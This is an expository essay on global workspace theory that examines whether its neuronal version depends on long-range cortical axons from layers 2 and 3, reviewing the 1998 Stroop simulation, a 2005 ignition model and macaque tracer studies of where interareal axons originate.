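# Long-range cortical axons and broadcast in global workspace theory

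## The workspace, the cortex and the question about wiring

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of them at once. Baars described this in psychological terms, and neuroscientists have since looked for the cells that carry it out. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed neurons with long fibres that run from one part of the cortex to another. Which brains and machines the theory could apply to depends on whether it requires these fibres or only something they make possible.

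### Many processors and one workspace

The specialised systems are called processors. Each works largely on its own. One recognises faces, another turns sound into words, and another keeps the body upright. Because they run in parallel, they can handle a huge amount of input between them, but one processor's result does not automatically reach the others. They share results through the global workspace, a store of limited capacity whose current content the brain makes available to many processors. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, compares the workspace to a theatre in which attention is a spotlight, the bright spot on the stage is the content of consciousness, and the processors are an audience in the dark.

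A woman at a party is deep in conversation while other people talk behind her. Her auditory system is analysing their voices, but she could not repeat a word they say. Then one of them speaks her name, and she hears it. Now she can say the name aloud, turn round to see who spoke, and remember an hour later that somebody mentioned her. The name is available to speech, movement and memory together, whereas the earlier talk had hardly any effect outside hearing.

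The psychologist Neville Moray reported in 1959 that some listeners notice their own name in speech they are ignoring, and FORRT's *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021. Most listeners in such experiments miss their name, so the signal from the same kind of sound can stay within the auditory system or spread beyond it.

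In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) distinguish three operations in a case like this. Uptake determines which information enters the workspace. Broadcast sends that information to a wide range of processors. Processing changes or combines information while it is in the workspace, as when the woman connects her name with a half-familiar voice and works out who is talking about her. Both deliberate and automatic attention govern uptake. Baars lists the brain stem, pain systems and emotional centres among the influences on automatic selection, and gives one's own name as an example of a signal that captures attention.

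Experiments support the limit on capacity. In the attentional blink, an experimenter shows two items in quick succession, and a viewer who attends to the first fails to see the second but can see it easily if they ignore the first. That fits a shared store in which one item can keep out the next. For evidence of broadcast, Baars describes experiments in which Dehaene and colleagues flashed words on a screen and hid some of them by showing another image straight afterwards. Hidden words set off activity in the brain's word-recognition areas and little beyond. When the same words were visible, they set off stronger activity there and much more in parietal and prefrontal cortex, towards the top and front of the brain. More than a dozen later studies found the same pattern with other methods. These results link widespread activity to awareness, but they don't show what carries the activity between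 areas.

Processors also communicate outside the workspace, so a connection between two of them need not be part of it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes processors as exchanging information along fixed or learned pathways, each serving its own task, whereas the workspace can link them in new combinations. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add that neighbouring processors can probably communicate directly, without taking up the shared channel, and that a person could not report these exchanges.

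### Access and experience

Following the philosopher Ned Block, researchers distinguish two senses of "consciousness." Information is access-conscious to the extent that a person can use it in reasoning, speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to hear the name.

Global workspace theory is primarily about access. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) say they will write "conscious access" where others might write "consciousness". In his Collège de France lecture course *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene likewise limits the subject to conscious access to content that people can report. But the theory's main proponents also believe that access is all there is to explain. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene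 and Naccache (2001) postulate that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state".

Block, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme and others disagree. They suggest that a person may already experience a strong stimulus without attending to it or being able to report it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, gives the example of the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes. The feeling may be there all day, outside the workspace, or it may appear only when one checks, much as a refrigerator light comes on only when one opens the door. Memory can't settle the question, because a person may have had the feeling two minutes ago and forgotten it. Schwitzgebel also raises the opposite possibility, that a speaker's wish to impress colleagues can affect many processes and shape a whole talk without ever coming to mind.

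Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, reply that the supposedly separate problem of experience will dissipate once science has explained in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information. This is a prediction, and someone who thinks there is more to experience than access has no reason yet to accept it. But researchers can study the wiring, including whether and by what route information reaches speech, memory and action, without agreeing on what experience is.

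### The cortex and its connections

The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, that covers the two hemispheres of the brain. Anatomists divide it into areas that differ in structure, connections and function. In most areas the cells lie in six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. As a rough guide, layers 2 and 3 send much of their output to other parts of the cortex, layer 4 receives much of the input from below, and layers 5 and 6 send many of their fibres to structures beneath the cortex.

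The main excitatory cells in the cortex, those that make other cells more likely to fire, are pyramidal neurons, named for the shape of their cell bodies. Like other neurons, each receives signals through branching dendrites and sends its own along an axon, a thin fibre that usually branches too. Some axons end nearby, while others leave the cortex, run through the white matter beneath it and re-enter the cortex in a different area. White matter is mostly axons and gets its colour from the fatty sheath around many of them.

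Local connections far outnumber long-range ones. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) estimated the number of long-range axons in the human brain, using an atlas with 180 cortical areas in each hemisphere. Brain scans can trace bundles of fibres but give only their relative strength, so the authors calibrated the scans against the corpus callosum, the bridge between the hemispheres, where anatomists had measured axon density under the microscope. They estimated that about 2.4 billion axons run between areas, while the cortex has some 11.5 billion pyramidal cells. This means that fewer than 22% of pyramidal cells send an axon out of their own area. About half of those axons reach only a neighbouring area, so under 11% of the cells connect to anything farther away.

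These figures are rough. When Rosen and Halgren repeated the calculation with a different way of tracing the fibres, the total was about a third as large, which makes long connections even rarer. *The highways and byways of the brain* (Hilgetag and Zikopoulos, 2022), a commentary on the study, calls the number of fibres between most areas astoundingly small.

The cortex also exchanges signals with the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain. Most signals from the senses pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and the cortex sends fibres back, so the two form loops. A signal from one cortical area can thus reach another either directly or through the thalamus. By Rosen and Halgren's count, the thalamus and the other main structures below the cortex that exchange signals with it together have less than 1% as many neurons as the cortex. A small group of cells can still matter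 a great deal if many signals pass through it. Baars's first candidate for the workspace, as Mashour and colleagues recount, was a diffuse activating system that runs through the brain stem and thalamus. By 2005 he was writing about fibres between cortical areas as well as fibres between cortex and thalamus.

The global neuronal workspace (GNW), the version developed by Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, assigns the main role to pyramidal neurons with long axons, especially those in layers 2 and 3. Researchers have therefore proposed more than one anatomical basis for the psychological theory.

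### Broadcast and reach

Broadcast is the event of sending one selected content to all or most processors at the same time. A unit's reach is the set of units it can influence, directly or through relays, regardless of what content it sends or whether that content has been selected. Reach is a property of the wiring, so it exists even when nothing is being sent.

Suppose a brain has just four processors, for hearing, speech, memory and movement, and that each has a line to each of the others. That makes twelve one-way lines. Over a few seconds they might carry the following:

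| From | To hearing | To speech | To memory | To movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | – | how loud the room is | the pitch of a voice | where a sound came from |
| Speech | the sound of the next word | – | the last word spoken | the beat of the sentence |
| Memory | an accent to expect | the next line of a story | – | where the glass stands |
| Movement | the noise a step will make | the timing of a breath | where the hand left the glass | – |

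All the connections are active and together they reach every destination, but they carry twelve different contents, each to a single destination. Broadcast requires one content to reach all of them, so this brain could run this way for years without broadcasting anything.

The wiring can also be written as a matrix *A*, with a one wherever one processor has a direct line to another and zeros elsewhere. The nonzero entries of *A*² and *A*³ show which processors are connected through one relay and through two. With four processors, these three matrices are enough to work out which processors each one can reach. But they don't record what travels along the lines, so two brains with the same *A* can differ in whether they broadcast.

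Eight lines can replace the twelve if each processor has one line into a shared store and one line out of it. The hearing processor sends the name to the store, which keeps other candidates out and broadcasts the name to all four processors at once. The saving grows quickly with the number of processors. Connecting every pair of 180 processors would take 32,220 one-way lines, but connecting each one to and from a store would take only 360. This matters for a brain of any size because axons take up space and use energy.

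A harder case keeps the twelve lines and has every processor constantly send its latest result to all the others. Every result now reaches every processor, but four contents are circulating at once and nothing has selected among them. This falls short of broadcast in the theory's sense, which also requires selection, though it isn't obvious how much that matters. Theorists also differ over how widely a content must spread. Dehaene holds that entry into the workspace is all-or-nothing, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Schwitzgebel explains, thought of it as a kind of fame, which a content can have to a greater or lesser degree.

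Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, applied the contrast to the design of artificial networks. In the usual design, every module exchanges information with every other, as text positions do through attention in language models. In their design, modules compete to write to a small set of memory slots, which all modules then read. They argue that pairwise exchange might limit coordination in unfamiliar situations, because each pair has to learn its own way of communicating.

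Having many connections may not ensure that a group of cells passes on much of what it receives. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, tested this in a simulated network of 64 nodes. Forty-eight nodes formed four specialist modules, and the other sixteen formed four small groups: one with varied two-way links to the specialists, one that mostly sent, one that mostly received, and a dense hub whose nodes all had nearly the same input. Kanai's method multiplies a matrix describing how the rest of the network drives a group by one describing how the group drives the rest. The product shows how many distinct signals can pass through the group.

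The dense hub passed signals on efficiently, but in effect it had only one signal to pass. A set that combined good receivers with good senders failed because no route inside it led from the receivers to the senders. Kanai's measures distinguished the group with varied two-way links from all of these. The result shows that counting connections can pick out the wrong group, but it is not evidence about brains, because the network was artificial and Kanai knew the right answer in advance.

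### What the theory might need

If the global neuronal workspace (GNW) account is right, the same neurons in the human brain have the long axons, connect distant cortical areas, and select and broadcast the content. Evidence that such neurons exist, or that damaging them impairs conscious access, would then fit several views of what the theory requires.

Whether the theory is about particular neurons or about what they do matters when it is applied to other animals. In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) point out that fish have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet in which the GNW account places its neurons. They propose that a memory structure related to the mammalian hippocampus served as the workspace in early vertebrates. Biologists can test this proposal if the theory is about what the neurons do, but if it is about pyramidal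 neurons in layers 2 and 3, the proposal fails however fish brains work. Computers raise the same problem more acutely, since they have no neurons and some of them connect every part to every other part.

Does global workspace theory require neurons with long axons, or something physically like them? Does it require only the selection and broadcast that those neurons are supposed to carry out, by any mechanism? Or would it be enough for every part of the system to reach every other part, with nothing selecting what gets sent?

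## The 1998 proposal and its simulation

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) introduced long axons into global workspace theory in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They asked why people see and move without noticing how they do it but have to concentrate to work out 37 − 9. They suggested that familiar tasks run on processors that already have the right links between them, and that effort begins when a task requires processors to work together in a new way. The amount of computation can't explain the difference, because recognising a face takes far more computation than subtraction does.

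### A workspace spread over many areas

Once people are conscious of something, they can judge it, memorise it, act on it or describe it. Dehaene and colleagues note that the cortex has no single "cardinal area" to which all other areas project. The brain must therefore achieve this flexibility without a central station that receives signals from every processor and sends signals back to all of them.

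The 1998 proposal distributes the central workspace across many cortical areas. Workspace neurons sit alongside the neurons of local processors, and long excitatory axons join them into one network, in which each can exchange signals with workspace neurons in other areas. The network connects to five kinds of processor: those for perception, for movement and speech, for long-term memory, for judging whether something is good or bad, and for directing attention. Its connections to the speech and movement processors allow a person to report what is in the workspace.

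The authors also used the wiring to explain why the workspace holds only one representation at a time. Connections within a processor are mostly local or of medium length, so several representations can exist side by side. But workspace neurons all belong to one interconnected network, and when one set of them becomes active, the rest are silent. A representation in the workspace can persist after the input that started it ends, until attention fails or the evaluation system rejects it and another takes its place.

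### Which neurons, and in which layers

Dehaene and colleagues started from an existing anatomical finding that they treated as settled. The long axons that link cortical areas, including those that cross between the hemispheres, come mostly from pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3.

They then proposed that different areas contain different proportions of workspace neurons, so no area is simply inside or outside the workspace. An area's contribution, they suggested, depends on the share of its pyramidal neurons that lie in layers 2 and 3. To find the areas with the highest share, they used the work of the anatomist Constantin von Economo, who in 1929 had sorted the human cortex into five types by the arrangement of its cells. They identified his type 2, found in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex), and his type 3, found in the lower parietal cortex.

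Von Economo's descriptions support this less directly than the citation suggests. Changeux and Dehaene (2008), in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, quote him as saying that type 2 has large, well-formed pyramidal cells in layers 3 and 5. In type 3 the cells are smaller, more slender and more numerous. He thus gave layer 5 the same prominence as layer 3. He was also describing how the cells looked, which doesn't show where their axons go. He did call the two types the chief station of the "higher psychic functions", but he was judging their function, not measuring their connections.

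The rule about areas also assumes that an area with more cells in layers 2 and 3 has more long axons, which the anatomy doesn't guarantee. Even if most long axons start in those layers, most cells there may have only short ones. Suppose one area has 600 of its 1,000 pyramidal cells in the upper layers, and a tenth of these have long axons, making 60. A second area has only 500 cells in the upper layers, but three in ten have long axons, making 150. The rule ranks the first area higher, although the second has more than twice as many long axons. This is a real problem if, as Rosen and Halgren later estimated, most pyramidal cells send no axon out of their own area.

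Layer 5 already had a subordinate role in the 1998 account. The workspace neurons, located in layers 2 and 3, connect to the thalamus through layer 5 cells, and the thalamus connects back. The authors proposed that these loops help keep workspace activity going and provide direct access to the processors.

### How the gate works

To make the hypothesis precise, Dehaene and colleagues simulated a small network. Each unit stands for about 100 neurons and has an activity level between 0 and 1. They built the network from many copies of a basic element with one excitatory unit and two inhibitory units. One inhibitory unit takes part in ordinary processing, and the other acts as a gate through which the workspace can reduce a processor's activity.

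An inhibitory unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and converts the total into an activity level with the function sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). This is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An excitatory unit keeps two totals. The descending total, *D*, comes from units higher in the hierarchy, such as workspace units acting on a processor. The ascending total, *A*, includes everything else. The unit's activity is

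*S* = sigmoid(*A* × *F*(*D*)).

The gating function *F* approaches 0 when the descending signal is strongly negative, equals 1 when there is no signal, and approaches 2 when the signal is strongly positive. Attention can therefore cancel an input or at most double it. Long axons are excitatory, so the workspace suppresses a processor indirectly, by exciting the inhibitory gating units next to it.

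The authors specified *F* only by its general shape and these three values. One curve that fits, *F*(*x*) = 2/(1 + e^−*x*), is enough for an illustrative calculation. Suppose the word "blue" appears in green ink. The word gives its unit an ascending input of 2, because reading is a strong habit, while the colour gives its unit an input of 1. The workspace then sends +2 to the colour unit and −2 to the word unit.

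| Unit | *A* | *D* | *F*(*D*) | *A* × *F*(*D*) | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, no descending signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Word, no descending signal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Colour, amplified | 1 | +2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Word, suppressed | 2 | −2 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The stimulus is the same, but the colour unit is now the more active of the two. The gate is multiplicative, so the descending signal has no effect when *A* is zero, and the workspace can only adjust activity already present in a processor.

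### Learning the Stroop task

The simulation uses the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and must name the ink colour. They are slow at it because they tend to read the word. Four input units stand for colour words and four for ink colours, while four other units stand for the spoken responses. Each word unit and each colour unit connects directly to the matching response unit, and the connections from the word units are stronger.

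The connections to and from the workspace are random but patchy. Each processor is most likely to contact units in one region of the workspace, with the probability falling off along a bell curve. Units in that region are likely to send connections back. Any two units are usually connected in one direction at most, so the two-way connections are between regions.

After each response the network receives a reward signal *R*, which is +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. This changes the connections between excitatory units by

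Δ*w* = ε *R* *S*pre (2*S*post − 1),

where ε sets the speed of learning, *S*pre is the activity of the sending unit and *S*post that of the receiving unit. After a correct answer, a connection from an active sender grows stronger if the receiver was more than half active and weaker if it was less. After an error the changes go the other way. The authors kept every such weight between 0 and an arbitrary maximum of 7.

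Reward also acts on the workspace directly. A vigilance signal *V* raises or lowers the activity of all workspace units through the same kind of gate. Each correct answer reduces *V* by a tenth, while each error moves it halfway to 1. If *V* is 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and it takes about ten correct answers to return it to 0.2. An error also temporarily halves the strength of connections between excitatory units that were active together. This breaks up the workspace pattern that produced the wrong answer, so another can form.

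The network first did two easy tasks, naming an ink colour with no word present and reading a word while ignoring the ink. The direct connections were enough for both. Some workspace units became active if vigilance started high, but they did not affect the answers, and vigilance soon fell.

The paper shows one run of 200 trials in detail. After trial 20, the authors switched to the Stroop task without warning. The network kept reading the words and made a string of errors. Vigilance rose, and changing groups of workspace units suddenly became active. For about 30 trials the network in effect tried one rule after another, and patterns that led to wrong answers tended not to return.

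The network eventually settled on a pattern that worked. The active workspace units excited the colour units, suppressed the word units through their gates, and excited one another strongly enough to stay active between trials. In repeated simulations with different initial connections, the network always found a pattern of this kind after 5 to 50 trials, though the units that took part varied. It had to find the rule by trial and error, whereas earlier models of the Stroop task had contained ready-made units for it.

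For a while the network could do the task only with the workspace active. Workspace activity stayed high even on the occasional trial where word and ink agreed. Vigilance fell after a run of correct answers, but any lapse in workspace activity led immediately to an error, which reactivated the workspace. Meanwhile the learning rule strengthened the direct connections from colours to responses and weakened those from words. The network produced longer and longer runs of correct answers without the workspace, until the processors could do the task alone.

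When the network had to wait and respond after the stimulus had gone, it again needed workspace activity, even to name a colour with no competing word. Loops between the workspace and the processors, and among the workspace units themselves, kept the colour active during the delay.

### What the simulation leaves out

The model's results depend on the patchy connections, the gate, the mutual excitation among workspace units and the learning from reward. Its equations contain no cortical layers, axon lengths or thalamus, and a unit counts as a workspace unit because of what it connects to. Relabelling these units as layer 5 cells or thalamic cells would leave the 200 trials unchanged. The claims that the neurons lie in layers 2 and 3 and have long axons come from the text around the simulation, and the simulation's success is no evidence for them.

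Changeux and Dehaene described their models' limits in similar terms. In models of this type, they did not try to represent activity within cortical columns or in the thalamus. They had also not been able to model such tasks with detailed spiking neurons, which are simulated cells that fire individual pulses.

The pattern of connections matters more to the result than their number. Dehaene and colleagues call the patchy wiring the crucial factor because it ensures that some region of the workspace already has roughly the right connections for reward to select. If every workspace unit had the same connections to every processor, the workspace would reach them all, but no region could favour colour over word. The explanation makes sense, but the paper reports no simulation with evenly spread connections to test it.

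The simulated workspace controls which of two pathways determines the response, but it doesn't broadcast the ink colour. Once the network has learned the task, the workspace pattern stays much the same from trial to trial while the colour changes, so the pattern can't represent the colour. It works more like a constant bias towards ink over words. The colour signal reaches the response units through its usual direct connection, and the workspace amplifies it on the way. This is enough for a model of effort, which is all the 1998 paper set out to provide, and the paper states that it does not try to describe a "conscious workspace" exhaustively.

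They also noted that the model could not detect novelty and had no representation of itself. It also lacked the specialised, nested circuits that they thought real workspace neurons might form. They did not know how varied the initial connections would have to be for one network to learn many tasks. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache still reported in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (2011) that a single architecture for all the tasks they had modelled was not in sight.

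### The prediction about brain imaging

Dehaene and colleagues' main prediction in 1998 was that the areas that become active in conscious, effortful tasks would be those with strong long-distance connections to other cortical areas, "presumably associated with dense cortical layers 2 and 3". They added that once scanners could separate the layers, scans might show different layers active in an area depending on whether its task was automatic or effortful. They also expected activity in distant areas to become more coordinated during effortful tasks.

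They used the simulation to predict how activity would change over time in areas rich in workspace neurons. These areas should be quiet during routine tasks and become active suddenly when a new task begins. Their activity should vary during the search for a rule, stay high while the task takes effort and fall with practice. It should return after an error and persist through a delay.

According to the authors, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, which lies towards the front of each hemisphere's inner surface, already fitted this description. In earlier experiments, both had been active during the Stroop task, and more so when the task was harder. Their activity fell as people practised a task and recovered when something new came up. The anterior cingulate became active when people made errors, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they had to find a new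 rule for sorting cards.

These experiments came before the model, so they show that it fits known facts. A later experiment was a better test. Changeux and Dehaene describe a study by Landmann and colleagues in which people had to discover a hidden sequence of four key presses by trial and error. Prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas became active during the search, and this activity collapsed once people were just repeating the sequence. It collapsed early when they could deduce the answer without waiting for the final reward. The workspace model predicts this, but any theory in which these regions deal with unfamiliar tasks would too.

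None of these experiments tests the anatomical half of the prediction, which would require comparing activity with connections across many areas. The 1998 paper supports that half by citing the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic's work on monkeys, which had described a dense network linking the dorsolateral prefrontal and lower parietal cortex with cingulate, temporal and memory-related areas. Her work shows that some of the relevant areas have long connections, but not that the best-connected areas are the most active or that layers 2 and 3 account for the activity.

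The anterior cingulate is hard to place in the 1998 proposal. The discussion of cortical layers singles out the dorsolateral prefrontal and lower parietal cortex, but in the imaging section the anterior cingulate replaces the parietal area. It is also listed among the evaluation processors, which makes it both part of the workspace and one of the systems the workspace draws on. An area can be both because the theory's workspace neurons are scattered, but a scan that shows the whole area active doesn't show which of its neurons were responsible.

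The proposal makes two further predictions. First, the gating inhibitory neurons should be active mainly when the workspace is suppressing a processor, whereas ordinary inhibitory neurons should be active during any kind of processing. Recordings from single cells could distinguish the two types. Second, the brain systems that signal reward and vigilance should send their fibres specifically to workspace neurons.

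### A second model, with layers and a thalamus

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated much of the anatomy that the Stroop model had left out, but their network did not perform a task. It has four areas, A to D, arranged in a hierarchy with A nearest the senses. Each area has one column of neurons for each of two competing stimuli. A column contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, divided equally among the upper layers, layer 4, the lower layers and a corresponding part of the thalamus.

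Signals going up the hierarchy leave the upper layers of one area and enter layer 4 of the next. Signals going down leave the upper and lower layers of an area and enter the upper and lower layers of every area below it. A descending signal now takes 5 milliseconds plus 3 for each level it crosses, so the trip from B to A takes 8 milliseconds and the trip from D to A takes 14.

A column on its own fired for about as long as its stimulus lasted. When long-distance connections joined the columns, very short stimuli still sent only a brief wave of activity up the hierarchy. Stimuli that lasted beyond a critical duration made the higher areas active enough to excite the lower ones in return, and all four areas kept firing together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. The authors call this sudden, self-sustaining state ignition. While it lasted, the neurons for the competing stimulus were inhibited.

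When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the descending connections, ignition disappeared, and firing again lasted only as long as the stimulus. When these connections were weaker or sparser, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition. The minimum duration also depended on arousal. A stimulus of 5 milliseconds could be enough with a strong arousal signal, but more than 30 milliseconds were needed with a weaker one.

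The authors presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus, which was near the threshold, 100 times. The first wave of activity varied little, but the second was either strong or absent. The network's spontaneous activity when the stimulus arrived determined whether the second wave occurred. Ignition could also begin without a stimulus, almost always in area D, and it then blocked stimuli that arrived while it lasted. The authors compare this with people who are so absorbed in a thought or task that they miss something in plain view.

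In this model, ignition depends on long-distance loops. The experiment doesn't show which layers the loops need, because the authors switched off the descending connections from the upper and lower layers together. They also say they did not try to capture what the different layers do. In the model's wiring, only the upper layers send signals up the hierarchy, but both the upper and lower layers send down the signals that make ignition possible. This gives the lower layers a larger role than they had in the 1998 text.

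The simulation also covers only part of the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux expected that in a fuller model, ignition would spread beyond areas C and D and so broadcast the identity of the stimulus. The 2011 chapter states that they assumed this wider broadcast and did not simulate it.

| | 1998 Stroop model | 2005 model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Stands for about 100 neurons | Single spiking neuron |
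| Layers and thalamus | None | Upper layers, layer 4, lower layers, thalamus |
| Effect of distance | None | Longer delays for descending signals |
| Workspace | Its own pool of units | Interconnected columns, with higher areas sustaining lower ones |
| Learns a task | Yes | No |
| What the workspace does | Selects between pathways | Sustains one stimulus across four areas |
| Broadcast to all processors | Not shown | Assumed beyond the top area |

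Dehaene and Changeux proposed an experiment on real brains in which researchers would cool or inactivate distant association areas. They predicted that neurons in the visual cortex would keep their first burst of firing but lose the second. They also cautioned that an experimenter may be unable to interrupt all of the brain's many descending loops, so the only effect might be a higher threshold for ignition, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

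### How the anatomy changed

The 1998 paper was about effort, but Dehaene and Naccache (2001) used the same long-distance neurons to explain how any information becomes conscious. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* notes that the original model was built for effortful tasks, with reward as a critical component, and that researchers later applied the hypothesis to simpler experiments such as masking, in which a second image hides the first. The Stroop simulation supports the broader theory only indirectly, because a person can see a flash without searching for a rule or earning a reward.

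By 2005, Dehaene and Changeux were contrasting their view more sharply with that of Baars, who had at first allowed only that connections within the cortex might need to be added to those of the brain stem and thalamus. They called long-distance cortical connections essential, especially those between the prefrontal cortex and the parietal and cingulate cortex. In their account, the cortex carries the content, but the thalamus and brain stem are still necessary because every column in the model has a thalamic part and an arousal signal from below the cortex controls whether ignition can happen.

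In 2008 Changeux and Dehaene repeated the 1998 rule about areas but qualified the claim about layers, writing that long fibres between areas come "primarily (though not exclusively)" from layers 2 and 3. In support, they cited Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the founder of modern neuroanatomy, who had noted in 1892 that pyramidal cells in these layers have long, branching axons and had called the pyramidal cells of the cortex "psychic cells". They also cited then-recent work by Guy Elston and others, which found that the dendrites of layer 3 cells become more complex from the back of the monkey brain towards the prefrontal cortex. This was a new kind of argument, because dendrites receive signals. A larger dendritic tree lets a cell gather more inputs but doesn't show how far its axon reaches.

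The list of areas also grew. The 1998 rule had named dorsolateral prefrontal and lower parietal cortex. Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the upper-layer cells are especially plentiful in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. Mashour and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the front of the temporal lobe, the front and back of the cingulate cortex, and the precuneus (a region on the inner side of the parietal lobe) may be equally important. They describe a core of densely interconnected areas, so their explanation relies less on the type of neuron and more on the network of regions it belongs to.

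Their review also gives layer 5 a new status, assigning a key role to large pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 "but also a contribution" to those in layer 5. Brain rhythms are one reason to include layer 5. The review describes simulations and recordings that link signals going up the hierarchy to fast rhythms from the upper layers, and signals coming down to slower rhythms that arise mainly in the lower ones. Since the workspace is supposed to act on processors through descending signals, an account confined to the upper layers would leave out much of the relevant activity.

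The 1998 rule scores an area by the share of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, so every extra pyramidal cell in layer 5 lowers the score. But if some of those layer 5 cells belong to the workspace, they should raise it. The more recent account, which adds layer 5, therefore needs a different measure, and a direct count of long axons would be an obvious choice.

In 2023, supporters of the GNW and of a rival theory, integrated information theory, published an agreed plan for testing the two against each other. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which Dehaene co-wrote, describes the workspace neurons as mostly pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3, "but also in layer 5". Its predictions concern which regions carry the content of an experience, when they become active and which of them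 synchronise. None depends on which layer a neuron is in, so the outcome would not change what scientists believe about layers.

Dehaene's lecture of February 2026 returns to the older emphasis on layers 2 and 3. One slide shows the phrase "large pyramidal neurons in layers II/III" beside drawings by Cajal and von Economo, and the Stroop simulation appears a few slides later. The lecture also presents the connected core of areas as a "rich club", a group of hubs densely linked to one another, and describes consciousness as a computational property that machines could have. Dehaene counts dendritic integration theory as converging with his own. It holds that consciousness depends on long-distance feedback arriving at the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells. Unlike the claim about layers 2 and 3, which is about where the long fibres begin, this theory is about where they end.

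## Which neurons have long axons and how much of the cortex they reach

The 1998 proposal assumed that the cortex's long axons start mainly in layers 2 and 3, and that neurons with these axons could link processors all over the cortex. Anatomists have since counted these neurons layer by layer in monkeys, traced single axons along their full length, and estimated how many axons run between areas of the human brain.

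### Where the long axons start

To find which cells send axons to an area of the cortex, anatomists inject a dye into that area. Axons that end there take up the dye and carry it back to their cell bodies, marking them wherever they lie in the cortex. Anatomists can then count the marked cells above and below layer 4. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, did this for 11 areas of the macaque cortex. For each pathway they calculated *S*/(*S* + *I*), where *S* is the number of marked cells in the upper layers and *I* the number in the deep layers.

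The visual system shows the pattern most clearly. Forward signals travel from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V2 and V4 to areas TEO and TEpd in the temporal lobe, and backward signals travel the other way.

| Direction | Pathway | Distance | Share of cells in upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | TEO to TEpd | 10.7 mm | 68% |
| Forward | V4 to TEpd | 16.5 mm | 95% |
| Forward | V2 to TEpd | 19.8 mm | 97% |
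| Backward | V2 to V1 | 9.3 mm | 42% |
| Backward | V4 to V1 | 14.8 mm | 30% |
| Backward | TEO to V1 | 14.9 mm | 10% |
| Backward | TEpd to V1 | 25.5 mm | 2% |

Layers 2 and 3 supply most of the axons in forward pathways but not in backward ones. Short pathways in both directions contain axons from the upper and deep layers, but this mixture decreases with distance. At the longest distances in the visual system, nearly all forward axons start in the upper layers and nearly all backward axons start in the deep layers.

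Backward pathways are too large a group to treat as an exception. Markov and colleagues found twice as many backward pathways as forward ones, although forward pathways contain more cells on average. Nearly 80% of the cells with axons shorter than 10 mm belonged to forward pathways, but about 60% of those with longer axons belonged to backward ones. In the simulations of 1998 and 2005, the workspace acts on processors through descending signals. In the visual system, long descending axons come mostly from layers 5 and 6.

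Markov and colleagues call a pathway forward if most of its cells lie in the upper layers, so forward pathways start there partly by definition. But earlier anatomists had seen the same pattern when they sorted pathways by whether they ran towards the front or the back of the brain. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* describes the same division in a smaller monkey, and *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* describes it in rodents. However, *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that most connections between areas of the mouse cortex come from the deep layers, with little variation from one area to another.

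The rule is least reliable for the pathways that matter most to the GNW. These pathways do exist in monkeys, where tracer studies cited by Melloni and colleagues found direct two-way connections among lateral prefrontal, posterior parietal and upper temporal cortex. But Markov and colleagues left prefrontal areas out of their analysis of distance because these areas tended to break the rules. Their method ordered seven visual areas consistently but found little sign of an order among the prefrontal and parietal areas they injected.

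The share of projecting cells that are in the upper layers varies among prefrontal pathways. In area 46d of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 68% of the cells that send axons to area 7A, about 36 mm away in the lower parietal cortex, are in the upper layers. The figures are 44% and 47% for two neighbouring prefrontal areas, 9/46d and 9/46v, and zero for a third, 46v. In the opposite direction, 26% to 30% of the cells in 7A that send axons to the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps direct the gaze, are in the upper layers.

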